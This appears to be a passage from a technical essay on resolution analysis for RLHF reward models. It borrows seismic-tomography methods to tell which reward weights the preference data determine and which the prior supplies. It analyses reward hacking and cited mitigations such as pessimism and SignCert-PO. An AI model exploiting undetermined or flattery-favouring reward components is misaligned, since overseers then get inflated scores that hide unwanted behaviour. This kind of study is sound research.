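Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two bases with the same initial leaning can agree even if the comparisons contributed nothing, as can ensemble members with the same starting weights. Base models could easily share such leanings, since their developers draw on much the same text. Ahrabian and colleagues estimated the mix of pretraining data behind several model families and found signs of substantial overlap between successive generations of Qwen.

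*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or from errors in the answer key. Even so, it would be unsafe to treat two good base models as independent sources of evidence.

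In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, changing only the pretraining seed often changed which summary a reward model chose, so the preference data had not determined those choices. But the reward models all favored lists, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed this.

A more troubling result from the 2025 token search is that Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", as answers to the "greatest thing" prompt. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference data caused this, since such words may appear disproportionately in rejected responses. That is plausible, but the agreement between the two bases can't confirm it, because both could have learned the association from pretraining text. A better test would be to remove the comparisons that mention these groups, retrain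 from the same base, and see whether the scores change.

### When the prior's contribution is welcome

A judgment that comes from the base model can still be correct. If no labeler has compared an answer that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia with one that warns against it, the resolution of that contrast could be close to zero. The reward model could still prefer the warning, because the base model's training text contains many like it. Labelers couldn't compare answers about every hazard of this kind.

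Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same preference data. The one built on the plain version got 64.7% of RewardBench's safety comparisons right, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version got 84.6%. The extra 20 points came from what the base model had learned before reward training began. *RewardUQ* similarly found that the starting model matters more than the uncertainty method. But more training of the base doesn't always help. For another model in the same study, Tulu 3, the overall score was 84.2 when the reward model started from the version fine-tuned on example answers, but 80.2 when it started from the finished version, which had two further stages of training.

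In the null space, the error is the distance between the prior mean and the true value. A prior mean of 0.8 for courtesy is better than zero whenever the true weight is above 0.4. The developer cannot tell from the comparisons whether it is, and so needs outside evidence. Benchmarks with agreed answers provide some for safety, and claims about arithmetic or chemistry can be checked against known facts.

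Whether love should rank above freedom has no correct answer. A developer who chooses Llama over Gemma for its accuracy also takes on Llama's ranking of values, probably without knowing it, and then trains a language model with the resulting reward model. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model means choosing values as well as performance. I would limit the practical recommendation to cases where people's values differ and the base models disagree. In those cases, the developer should either ask labelers about that contrast directly or disclose which base model the ranking came from.

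## Computing resolution for a neural reward model

A base swap requires training a second reward model, and it reveals only the contrasts on which the two bases disagree. Resolution analysis requires only one reward model and its training pairs. The calculation takes minutes for a linear head. It is possible for a whole network but takes a lot of compute, and two other kinds of test don't require the matrix.

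A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no resolution analysis of a reward model. The closest match was *Residual Reward Models*, which estimates only the single most probable reward. The procedures below are established in geophysics, and the numbers for reward models come from worked examples, not published results.

### A linear head

Take a head with 4,096 features and 62,000 training pairs. The calculation has six steps.

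1. Run the frozen network on both responses in every pair and save the differences u, which fill about 1 GB.
2. Use the trained head to predict the probability p of each observed choice, and set w = p(1 − p).
3. Add up w·u·uᵀ over the pairs to get F.
4. Find the λ that applies to a summed loss.
5. Calculate the eigenvalues f of F and add up f/(f + λ) to get the trace of R.
6. For each contrast δ, solve (F + λI)x = Fδ. The solution x is Rδ, so the contrast's resolution is δ·x divided by δ·δ.

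Forming F takes about a trillion multiplications, and computing its eigenvalues takes a similar amount of work, so a laptop can do both in a few minutes. F occupies 134 MB. Running the language model on 124,000 responses takes more compute than the algebra, but it requires only a single forward pass, which takes less than a pass of full training. With 26 million pairs, step 3 would take about 400 times as long, but F would stay the same size.

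If the developer stopped training early instead of using a penalty, step 4 has no exact answer. The developer can then refit the head on the saved features with an explicit penalty, which is quick and gives a known λ.

### A whole network

When training changes every layer, the reward is no longer linear in the weights. Near the trained weights, however, a small change Δθ changes a response's reward by approximately g·Δθ, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. The difference g(preferred) − g(rejected) then replaces u, and the formulas for F and R stay the same. *Space-Varying Iterative Restoration of 2-D Inversion Models Computed from Marine CSEM Data* (Li, Thorkildsen and colleagues, 2022) does the equivalent for electromagnetic surveys of the seabed, building R from the derivatives at the final model because the problem is nonlinear.

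F is far too large to store for a whole network, but the calculations only require multiplying it by a vector v, and

Fv = Σ w (u·v) u.

The number u·v is the rate at which a pair's reward gap changes as the weights move along v. Standard software can compute it for every pair without forming any matrix, and one backward pass then gives the weighted sum. Each product takes roughly as much compute as one or two passes of ordinary training.

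The developer finds the resolution of a contrast by solving the equation in step 6 with conjugate gradients, a method that improves a trial solution using one product per iteration.

Lanczos iteration finds the leading eigenvectors. It starts from a random vector, multiplies by F repeatedly, and keeps only the part of each result that is perpendicular to the earlier ones. After k products, the eigenvalues of a small k by k matrix approximate the largest eigenvalues of F. Minkoff used the connection between Lanczos iteration and conjugate gradients to get an approximate resolution matrix with very little extra computation. The approximation was very good near large events in the seismic data.

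An incomplete set of eigenvectors still gives useful limits on a contrast's resolution. Suppose the eigenvectors found so far account for 60% of the contrast's squared length and contribute 0.55 to its resolution. If the smallest eigenvalue found is λ/9, every remaining direction has a resolution of at most 0.1. The other 40% of the contrast can then add at most 0.04, so its resolution is between 0.55 and 0.59.

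Averaging qᵀRq over many random probe vectors q, whose entries are each +1 or −1, estimates the trace of R. In the three-feature example with forty-four comparisons, qᵀRq is 1.82 when the first two entries of q have the same sign and 1.00 when they differ. The average is 1.41, the trace found earlier. Each probe requires solving one linear system. For a trace of 1,000, a single probe has a standard error of at most 45, and averaging ten probes lowers that bound to about 14.

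Probing can also estimate the diagonal of R. Bogiatzis, Ishii and Davis (2016), in *Towards using direct methods in seismic tomography*, warn that these estimates, though accurate, omit the off-diagonal entries, which show leakage between parameters. Some structures of R also require many probes.

The trace alone gives little information about a whole network. The rank of F cannot exceed the number of pairs, so 62,000 pairs leave at least 99.99% of the directions in a billion-dimensional weight space undetermined. Many of these directions barely affect the score of any realistic response, so the resolution of particular contrasts is more informative.

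A hundred products would take as much compute as 100 to 200 training passes, and reward models often train for only one pass. Using a random subset of pairs and scaling up the result takes less compute, but it can miss rare comparisons. If 62 of the 62,000 pairs vary in courtesy, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case courtesy would appear to be in the null space.

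### How seismologists cope with size

Seismologists have been able to calculate the resolution matrix R exactly for large problems for some time. Boschi (2003), in *Measures of resolution in global body wave tomography*, computed the full matrix for a global model of the Earth by splitting the work between processors. The iterative solvers that seismologists normally use do not produce R, so it has to be computed separately.

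Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024), in *A concept for the global assessment of tomographic resolution and uncertainty*, divided the Earth's mantle into a grid of 153,323 points and used 79,765 travel times. A full resolution matrix for this grid would need about 190 GB, so they calculated one row at a time, using the SOLA method to design a separate average around each point. Every row uses the same 2 GB matrix, with only about 2% nonzero entries, so processors can work on different rows independently. A GPU solved each row 50 to 100 times faster than a single CPU.

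A reward model needs far fewer solves, because a developer might care about a few hundred contrasts instead of every weight.

Nobody can inspect all 153,323 rows as three-dimensional images, so Freissler and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each average and record its width in each direction. They also calculate a "focus" score, which flags averages that the Gaussian describes badly. Near the East Pacific Rise, one average is centred about 190 km deeper than its target and has substantial weight elsewhere, so its width alone would be misleading.

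A similar check for rewards is the share of the squared norm of Rδ that lies along δ. For correctness alone, the forty original comparisons give Rδ = (0.45, 0.45, 0) and a share of 50%, because correctness and length contribute equally. The four extra comparisons raise the share to 92%.

Despite these methods, many researchers skip the calculation. Minkoff wrote in 1996 that computing the matrix exactly was not common practice because it took too much computation, and cited a problem with only 576 unknowns that took about three hours. In 2024, Freissler and colleagues still found relatively few global studies that measured how resolution varies from place to place. The amount of computation is a good reason to skip the calculation for a whole network, but not for a linear head with a few thousand weights.

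### Synthetic recovery tests

The most common alternative in seismology is to make up a model of the Earth, calculate the data it would produce, and check whether the usual method recovers the model. For a reward model, the developer would choose a known reward, use it to relabel the real training pairs, retrain with the original settings, and compare the result with the known reward. Training on the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, instead of sampling a winner for each pair, keeps label noise out of the comparison.

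*On the use of sensitivity tests in seismic tomography* (Rawlinson and Spakman, 2016) shows that a noise-free test returns R times the invented model. For a reward model, the result also includes the prior's contribution, (I − R)θ0, which can look like successful recovery. If the prior mean for courtesy is 0.8 and the known reward gives courtesy a weight of 1, retraining on the original forty pairs returns 0.8. This looks like 80% recovery, although no pair involves courtesy.

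A control run corrects this. The developer labels the pairs once with the fitted reward and once with the fitted reward plus a small known change, retrains on each set, and subtracts the first result from the second. The prior's contribution cancels, leaving R times the known change. For courtesy, the difference is zero. Keeping the change small keeps the reward gaps, and therefore w, close to their values in the real fit. Rawlinson and Spakman similarly advise using the ray paths from the real Earth model, because seismic waves would follow different paths through the invented model.

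Small tests of this type already exist in reward learning. Fang and colleagues simulated data with known reward means and variances and found that their two-threshold method recovered both, while methods that used only preferences did not. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) learns rewards from both human preferences and synthetic preferences generated from a known reward. These experiments test a learning method, whereas a resolution test would use the pairs and settings of a particular reward model.

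The usual seismic version is the checkerboard test, in which the invented Earth alternates between fast and slow blocks. Lévêque and colleagues showed a serious weakness of this test in 1993. They constructed a case in which the method recovered a fine checkerboard perfectly but could hardly recover a coarse one with the same ray paths, because the coarse pattern lay almost entirely in the null space.

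The same failure is easy to produce with two reward features. Suppose the developer has forty comparisons in which the correct answer is always shorter, so u = (1, −1, 0). The prior mean is zero, λ = 2 and w = ¼.

| Known weights on correctness and length | Recovered weights |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.91, −0.91) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.45, −0.45) |

In the first test, the data appear to determine both weights well, but the second test shows that they do not. Rawlinson and Spakman conclude that such tests can only expose a lack of resolution. They recommend isolated spikes, as in the last row, because a spike shows how one feature spreads into others. They also recommend testing structures of several sizes.

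"Resolution Analysis for Reward Models" warns against using the fitted model as the invented one, because retraining tends to return it almost unchanged. In the original example, the correct answer is always longer, so a rater who values only correctness produces fitted weights of (0.45, 0.45, 0). Relabeling the pairs with those weights and retraining gives (0.41, 0.41, 0), a recovery of 91%. The test does not reveal that the fitted model attributed half of the preference to length.

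Deleting a feature from the fitted model is more informative. If the developer sets the length weight to zero, relabels the pairs with (0.45, 0, 0) and retrains, the result is (0.21, 0.21, 0). A preference for length reappears although the new labels were made without one. Rawlinson and Spakman suggest the same test for suspicious structures in the Earth, such as a sinking slab of the ocean floor.

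Each test requires at least one training run, but random inputs can extract more information from a run. *Resolution tests revisited* (Trampert, Fichtner and Ritsema, 2013) uses a single random Earth model to find the average distance over which an image blurs, with as much computation as one checkerboard test. The method assumes that each estimate depends mainly on the true value at the same place. *Resolution analysis by random probing* (Fichtner and van Leeuwen, 2015) extends the approach to measure trade-offs between different parameters. Trade-offs have a direct equivalent for reward weights, but blurring distances do not, because the weights have no natural order in space.

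### Null-space searches

A null-space search starts from the fitted reward and changes it as much as possible without worsening its fit to the data. If the resulting reward reverses the ranking of two responses, the data did not determine that ranking.

Deal and Nolet developed the method in *Nullspace shuttles* (1996) because smoothing a finished image of the Earth usually worsens its fit to the data. They take the difference between the original image and the smoothed one, remove the part that would change the predicted data, and add the rest to the original.

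In the example with forty longer correct answers, a developer might ask whether the length weight in (0.45, 0.45, 0) is necessary. Removing it would change the weights by (0, −0.45, 0). Applying only the part of this change in the null space, (0.23, −0.23, 0), gives new weights of (0.68, 0.23, 0). Every prediction about the forty pairs stays the same, but the predicted chance that a short correct answer beats a long incorrect one rises from 50% to 61%. A larger step in the same direction would raise it further.

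For matrices too large to decompose, *Interior soft x-ray tomography with sparse global sampling* finds the null-space part of an image by repeated multiplication. We can do the equivalent for a reward change v by repeatedly replacing v with v − sFv, where s is a small step size. Each step shrinks the parts of v that affect the predictions and leaves the null-space part unchanged. The parts along directions with small eigenvalues shrink slowly, so the number of steps determines which of these directions count as undetermined.

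Real searches let the loss rise slightly above its minimum, since noisy data never require an exact fit. If the summed loss may rise by ε, a reward gap can move by √(2ε) standard errors, so ε = 2 allows a move of two standard errors. A tolerance set on the average loss can be far too loose. With 62,000 pairs, raising the average by 0.001 raises the sum by 62, which allows a move of about 11 standard errors.

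The developer must also decide whether the loss includes the penalty. With the penalty and λ = 2, a tolerance of 2 lets the courtesy weight move by 1.41, or two posterior standard deviations, so in the linear case this search only reproduces the posterior. If the loss omits the penalty, the courtesy weight can move without limit. This second search is the relevant one for separating what the data determine from what the prior supplies, although the developer may want to cap the weight at some largest plausible value.

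The target should be a reward gap between responses to the same prompt, because a search for the largest change in a single score would only find the free constant for that prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the reward of one reference action makes the maximum-likelihood reward unique. Their result applies when every action has its own separate reward, so other null-space directions can remain when a model's features are correlated.

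Nonlinear problems need a more elaborate search. *Hamiltonian Nullspace Shuttles* (Fichtner and Zunino, 2019) treats the fitted model as a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the misfit. The particle starts near the lowest point with kinetic energy ε. Because total energy is constant, the misfit can never rise by more than ε. The analyst chooses the initial direction to add a particular feature to the model. In a test with 2,800 unknowns and 72 travel times, the search added an oval region of altered wave speed. In a test with 1,760 unknowns and 440 magnetic measurements, the chosen feature barely appeared, which indicated that the data ruled it out.

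In *Full-waveform inversion uncertainty analysis with null-space shuttles*, Keating and Innanen (2019) searched directly for the largest change in one quantity. They simulated an underground region with unusual density, wave speed and absorption, then tried to remove these anomalies. With sensors only at the surface, the search largely removed the density and absorption anomalies while changing the objective by less than 1%, but the low wave speed remained. With sensors on all four sides, more of the density anomaly also remained. Each round of the search took 40 matrix–vector products, compared with about 400 for the original fit.

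The search would take more compute relative to training for a neural reward model, because such a model often trains in one pass over the data, while each step of the search needs its own pass. An approach that takes less compute is to use the linear approximation to find a promising direction, then move the weights along it and check the true loss after each move.

*Toward Quantifying Uncertainty in Travel Time Tomography Using the Null-space Shuttle* (de Wit, Trampert and van der Hilst, 2012) offers a simple criterion for the results. A feature of the Earth is accepted as robust only if its sign is the same in every model consistent with the data. Regions of fast waves in the lower mantle met this criterion, while slow regions beneath Hawaii, Iceland and Africa were robust to varying degrees. For a reward model, the sign of a gap gives the ranking of two responses. Suppose the forty-four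 comparisons put the gap at 1 for both the contrast (1, 1, 0) and the contrast (1, −1, 0). With ε = 2, the ranking is robust for the first contrast, whose gap can range from 0.37 to 1.63, but not for the second, whose gap can range from −1 to 3.

With a neural network, a successful search is stronger evidence than a failed one because it produces a reward that fits the data and reverses the ranking. A search may fail only because the optimizer got stuck.

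### Dependence on scaling and λ

λ and the units of the features both affect the prior, so a critic could object that a developer can get almost any resolution by changing them. The developer should therefore choose both for reasons that don't depend on the resolution they want.

Automatic rescaling can hide the problem the analysis is meant to find. *On tomography velocity uncertainty in relation with structural imaging* (Messud, Guillaume and Lambaré, 2020) describes a common way to make large seismic systems easier to solve, which is to divide each column of the matrix by its length. If a developer did this to the feature differences and then applied the same λ to every weight, each diagonal entry of F would be ¼ when w = ¼. The formality weight would then appear to have as much data behind it as any other, even though the compared responses differed in formality by only 0.002. It is safer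 to scale each feature by how much it varies among the responses that the reward model will score in use.

A small λ also makes resolution look better than the evidence warrants. With λ = 0.001, the formality weight has a resolution of 98%, but its standard error is still about 4. A report should therefore give the resolution for several values of λ, together with the standard error.

### Choosing contrasts that people can read

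The weights of a neural network have no individual meaning. A developer can rotate the features of a linear head and rotate the weights to match without changing any score. The rotation changes the diagonal of R, but if every weight has the same penalty, it doesn't change the resolution of the contrast between two given responses.

To study courtesy, a developer could write a courteous and a curt version of the same answer for each of 200 prompts. Each pair will also differ in incidental ways, such as word choice. Averaging the 200 feature differences reduces these incidental effects if they vary randomly between prompts. Averaging does not remove a systematic difference, such as courteous answers being longer, so the developer should match the lengths or check Rδ for leakage.

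A list of named contrasts can still omit something important. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 400,000 preferences. For each response, it measures how close the model's internal representation is to the average representation for each of several kinds of preference. Some responses are far from every average, and the basis for their rewards remains unclear.

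A developer can look for missing contrasts by computing the resolution of many response pairs from actual use, then reading the pairs with the lowest resolution. With a linear head and 100,000 pairs, the computation takes a few trillion multiplications.

### When the features change during training

The linear approximation for a whole network has to hold all the way from the starting weights to the trained ones, because R describes how much of the prior mean survives. If training changes the features substantially, the approximation can fail. Rawlinson and Spakman describe the same difficulty in seismology, where errors in the estimated ray paths affect the next Earth model and so the next set of paths. The R calculated at the end then only approximates the true one.

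The developer can check the approximation with little compute by using the gradients at the trained weights to predict the network's scores before training, then comparing these predictions with the actual starting scores. Large errors mean R is unreliable. If the errors are small, the developer can run a few synthetic recovery tests with full retraining and compare the results with Rδ. Retraining lets the features change, so it tests the approximation directly.

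### What frozen features leave out

A linear head on a frozen network avoids that problem, but *R* then describes only the distinctions that the features contain. If a courteous and a curt answer have the same z, then δ is zero and the resolution is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

A missing quality is more dangerous when it accompanies one of the features. Suppose the only feature is correctness, and every correct answer in the training pairs is also courteous. Labelers give correctness and courtesy weights of 1 each. With thousands of comparisons, the resolution of the single weight exceeds 0.99, and the weight approaches 2. The model then overrates correct answers that are curt, and the error can't be detected from R.

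Theoretical work often makes the same simplification. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) calls linear rewards standard in research on learning from preferences, and says a more general reward would add an approximation error to its bounds. R does not include that error.

The developer can detect some omissions by separately training a classifier to distinguish courteous from curt answers using only z. If the classifier does no better than chance on new answers, the head probably cannot learn the distinction either. If it does better, the features contain the information, and the developer can use resolution analysis to check whether the preference data determined the weight the head gives to courtesy.

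### Biased raters and wrong choice models

The "true" weights in the formula for R are the weights behind the labelers' choices. If labelers consistently prefer flattery, more comparisons will improve the resolution of that preference, and the reward model will learn to reward flattery more reliably. Detecting the bias requires other evidence, such as expert labels or answers the developer can check.

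The formula also assumes that labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* studies tasks with several steps, where people may instead prefer the sequence with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible behaviour. The paper cites a 2024 result that when choices are based on regret, fitting the usual model, which adds up rewards, recovers the advantage function. This function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available.

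The advantage of an optimal action is always zero. If a robot loses one point for every step it takes towards a goal, the learned reward for each necessary step would therefore be 0 instead of −1. Such rewards can still produce good behaviour in the original task, but they omit the penalty for each step, which could matter in another environment. R would not reveal the substitution, because its derivation assumes the choice model is correct.

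A synthetic recovery test can measure the damage from a specific mistake of this kind. The developer generates labels from a known reward using the regret model, fits them with the usual model, and compares the fitted reward with the known one. The paper also reports experiments that try to reduce the mismatch by influencing people to choose as the model assumes.

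## When undetermined parts of a reward affect behaviour

A low resolution matters in practice only if the undetermined part of the reward changes what the language model does. For a contrast δ, the fitted reward gap is the sum of three terms:

δᵀRθ_true + δᵀ(I − R)θ0 + δᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹s.

The gap between the rewards of two answers has three parts, which come from the labelers' preferences, the prior and the noise in the labels. One example uses the forty-four comparisons with λ = 2, a rater who values only correctness, and a prior mean of 0.8 for courtesy. When a correct but curt answer is compared with an incorrect but courteous one of the same length, δ is (1, 0, −1). The data part of the gap is 0.70, the prior part is −0.80, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29. The expected gap is −0.10, so the model slightly favours the incorrect answer, although the rater would choose the correct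 one 73% of the time.

Subtracting the prior part, as the satellite researchers do, leaves the data part plus noise, which a single fit cannot separate.

### How a reward weight moves the policy

Reinforcement learning uses the total reward, so a gap that comes from the prior changes the language model as much as an equal gap that comes from the data. (The free constant for each prompt is an exception, since it cancels.) The size of the change is easy to calculate if the features of the reference model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(θ·z/β). The result is another Gaussian with the same covariance, and its mean has moved by

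Σθ/β.

For a single feature with variance 1, for example, exp(−z²/2) times exp(θz/β) is proportional to exp(−(z − θ/β)²/2).

Suppose courtesy has a variance of 1 and does not correlate with the other features, and its weight of 0.8 comes entirely from the prior rather than from raters' judgments. With β = 0.5, training raises average courtesy by 1.6 standard deviations, so the average response becomes more courteous than about 95% of the responses the model gave before training.

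The developer would see the average reward rise by 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and might conclude that training had worked. But if the labelers dislike courtesy, with a true weight of −1, the reward they would assign falls by 1.6. This is reward hacking, which Bou and colleagues also saw when they trained on their first-round posterior mean.

An undetermined weight can also shift features whose own weights the comparisons determine. If response length and courtesy have a correlation of 0.5, the same courtesy weight raises average length by 0.8 standard deviations even when the length weight is zero.

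The formula is unrealistic for large shifts. With β = 0.1 it gives a shift of 8 standard deviations, far beyond anything the reference model would produce. Picking the best of several responses limits the shift, but the size of the weight then matters less. If 16 responses differ only in courtesy, the highest-scoring one is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for any positive weight, even 0.001.

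### A prior mean of zero

A prior mean of zero can also lead to a worse policy. The reward then doesn't depend on courtesy, so if people care about courtesy, the policy won't make an improvement they would have wanted. With a true weight of 1, the best policy would raise courtesy by 2 standard deviations.

The cost of a wrong weight has a simple form in the Gaussian case. If training uses θ̂ and the true weights are θ, the true reward minus the KL penalty falls short of its best possible value by

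(θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ)/(2β).

| True courtesy weight | Loss with a prior mean of 0.8 | Loss with a prior mean of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −1 | 3.24 | 1.00 |

A weight of zero does not keep courtesy constant either. The forty original comparisons gave weights of (0.45, 0.45, 0). If longer responses tend to be curter, with a correlation of −0.5, rewarding length lowers average courtesy by 0.45 standard deviations, and the reward does not penalize the decline.

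### Lowering uncertain rewards

Pessimism is the practice of lowering a reward when it is uncertain, so that training favours responses whose quality is better established. Hahami and colleagues derive a general rule by imagining an adversary who replaces the distribution of plausible rewards with a worse one. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The lowest total of average reward and cost is

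−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

Three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores follow from the general rule. The result approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The Gaussian version is the variance penalty, whose coefficient developers normally tune by hand.

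Suppose four reward models give a response scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 0.5 and the lowest score is −1.

| β | General rule | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | −0.93 | −9.50 |

With a small β, the variance penalty gives a reward far below every ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the penalty as a default for small ensembles.

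The coefficient 1/(2β) is partly a convention, because Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, and say that the two need not match. They also derive an optimistic rule, μ + σ²/(2β), from a Bayesian argument, so uncertainty does not always call for caution. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that if the prior is right, the posterior mean is the best training reward on average, so pessimism is better understood as protection against a wrong prior.

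In the courtesy example, the weight has a posterior variance of 0.5, so a response with courtesy z has a reward variance of 0.5z². With β = 0.5, the effective reward is

0.8z − 0.5z².

The pessimistic reward peaks at z = 0.8, whereas the original reward, 0.8z, rises without limit. With the KL penalty also applied, the policy's average courtesy is 0.53, so pessimism removes two-thirds of the original shift of 1.6.

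This calculation measures courtesy relative to the reference model's average. If that average were at z = 3 on the developer's scale, the penalty would treat ordinary courtesy as highly uncertain. Training would then lower average courtesy by 1.47 standard deviations, even though the estimated weight is positive. Using the variance of the difference between each response and an average response to the same prompt avoids this error.

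### When the uncertainty is too small

Pessimism fails if σ is small where the resolution is zero. If all members of an ensemble start with a courtesy weight of 0.8, the effective reward stays at 0.8z and the policy moves by the full 1.6 standard deviations. A Bayesian head with λ = 200 gives the courtesy weight a variance of 0.005, which reduces the shift only to 1.57 standard deviations.

Hahami and colleagues state that, in general, the variance helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. For a linear head, a developer can use resolution to check this. If a contrast has low resolution, its σ depends mainly on the prior's width, so the developer needs a separate reason to believe that width. Without one, the developer can subtract the prior part from the reward, but this leaves a courtesy weight of zero and has the drawbacks described above.

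Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a form of pessimism that measures uncertainty without preference labels. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error means the response is unusual, so the method lowers its reward. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generate 512 answers to each reasoning question and selected one.

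| Test | Reward model alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty reduced reward hacking. With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidates grew. But on the two tests outside the penalty's training data, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers.

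This method would not detect the courtesy problem. If typical responses include both courteous and curt ones, the small network learns to predict the features of both, so neither receives a large penalty. The comparisons could still contain no information about which kind people prefer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards when either uncertainty about the reward or disagreement among annotators is high. It reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds, which are much simpler than language.

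Pan and colleagues use the width of their conformal intervals to reduce the influence of unreliable scores on training. They illustrate the need with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded answer gets a score of 20, which raises the group's average to 9, so training would discourage a genuinely helpful answer with a score of 8. Their method multiplies each answer's training signal by

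signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance).

If the two variances are equal, the answer has half its usual influence. The experiments test only how well the method predicts rewards on existing datasets and leave its effect on a trained language model to future work.

### When the training signal has the wrong sign

Pan and colleagues' example uses a common training method in which the language model writes several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign pushes the model in the wrong direction.

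Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how easily each sign could change. For a linear head, the smallest change to the weights that reverses the sign of an advantage A has length

Δ = |A|/‖z − z̄‖,

where z̄ is the group's average feature vector. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. A response with a large Δ keeps almost all of its influence, while one with Δ below ε has its advantage reversed. The developer sets ε through the fraction of responses to reverse. The calculation uses only the head's weights and the new responses, so it adds almost nothing to training time.

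In the experiments, a stronger "gold" model stands in for human judgment. It labels the preference pairs used to fit a smaller reward model and later evaluates the trained language model. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to reference answers from the dataset. The ensemble penalty lowers the reward for responses on which three reward models disagree.

| Task and language model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Ensemble penalty | SignCert-PO |
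|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The largest gain, for Pythia 1B, is partly due to the poor final result of ordinary training, whose win rate reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. Stopping ordinary training at the right time would have recovered most of the difference. The gain also depends on the fraction of reversed responses. With 40% reversed, the win rate was 60.0%, but with 10% it was about 20%, no better than ordinary training. Ono and colleagues chose the fraction using the gold model's judgments on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could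 not do. They tuned the other methods in the same way, and an independent judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order.

The results give little support to penalties based on ensemble disagreement. For Pythia 1B, the penalized model was worse after reinforcement learning than before it, and larger reward models in the ensemble did not help. On instructions, however, training with the penalty did better than ordinary training.

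SignCert-PO does not use F, so it treats a weight change in a well-resolved direction as just as plausible as one in the null space. In an appendix, Ono and colleagues derive a Bayesian alternative that does use F. If the head's weights have posterior covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, the chance that the advantage has the wrong sign is

N(−|A|/s), where s² = (z − z̄)ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹(z − z̄),

and N(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The paper reports no experiments with this version.

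The three-feature example shows how much the two versions can differ. Suppose that after forty-four comparisons, two responses each have an advantage of 0.8 and differ from their group's average by one unit, the first along (1, 1, 0) and the second in courtesy. Both have a Δ of 0.8, so SignCert-PO gives them the same weight. The chance of a wrong sign is about 0.01% for the first and 13% for the second. Like the variance penalty, this probability can mislead under a narrow prior. With λ = 200, it is practically zero for the second response.

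*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a related formula for a judge whose scores contain independent random errors. If the errors have the same variance as the true rewards, a response one standard deviation from the average of a group of eight gets the correct sign 86% of the time. Such errors tend to average out over many training steps, but an error in the courtesy weight does not because it favours courteous responses at every step.

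### Choosing comparisons to raise resolution

Collecting the missing comparisons directly reduces the prior's share of the reward. Eight pairs of answers that differ only in courtesy give f = 2, which equals λ, so they raise the resolution of courtesy to 0.5. A resolution of 0.9 takes 72 pairs, as calculated earlier.

The table below shows the effect on the policy if the labelers are indifferent to courtesy, with a prior mean of 0.8 and β = 0.5. Scatter is the standard deviation of the shift across repeated labelings.

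| Courtesy pairs | Resolution | Expected weight | Expected shift in courtesy | Scatter of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 72 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

With eight pairs, the expected shift halves, but random variation in so few labels can move it almost as much as the prior does.

When several contrasts have a low resolution, the policy formula can help to decide between them. If the prior's width is realistic, averaging the loss from wrong weights over the posterior gives an expected loss of

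trace(Σ(F + λI)⁻¹)/(2β).

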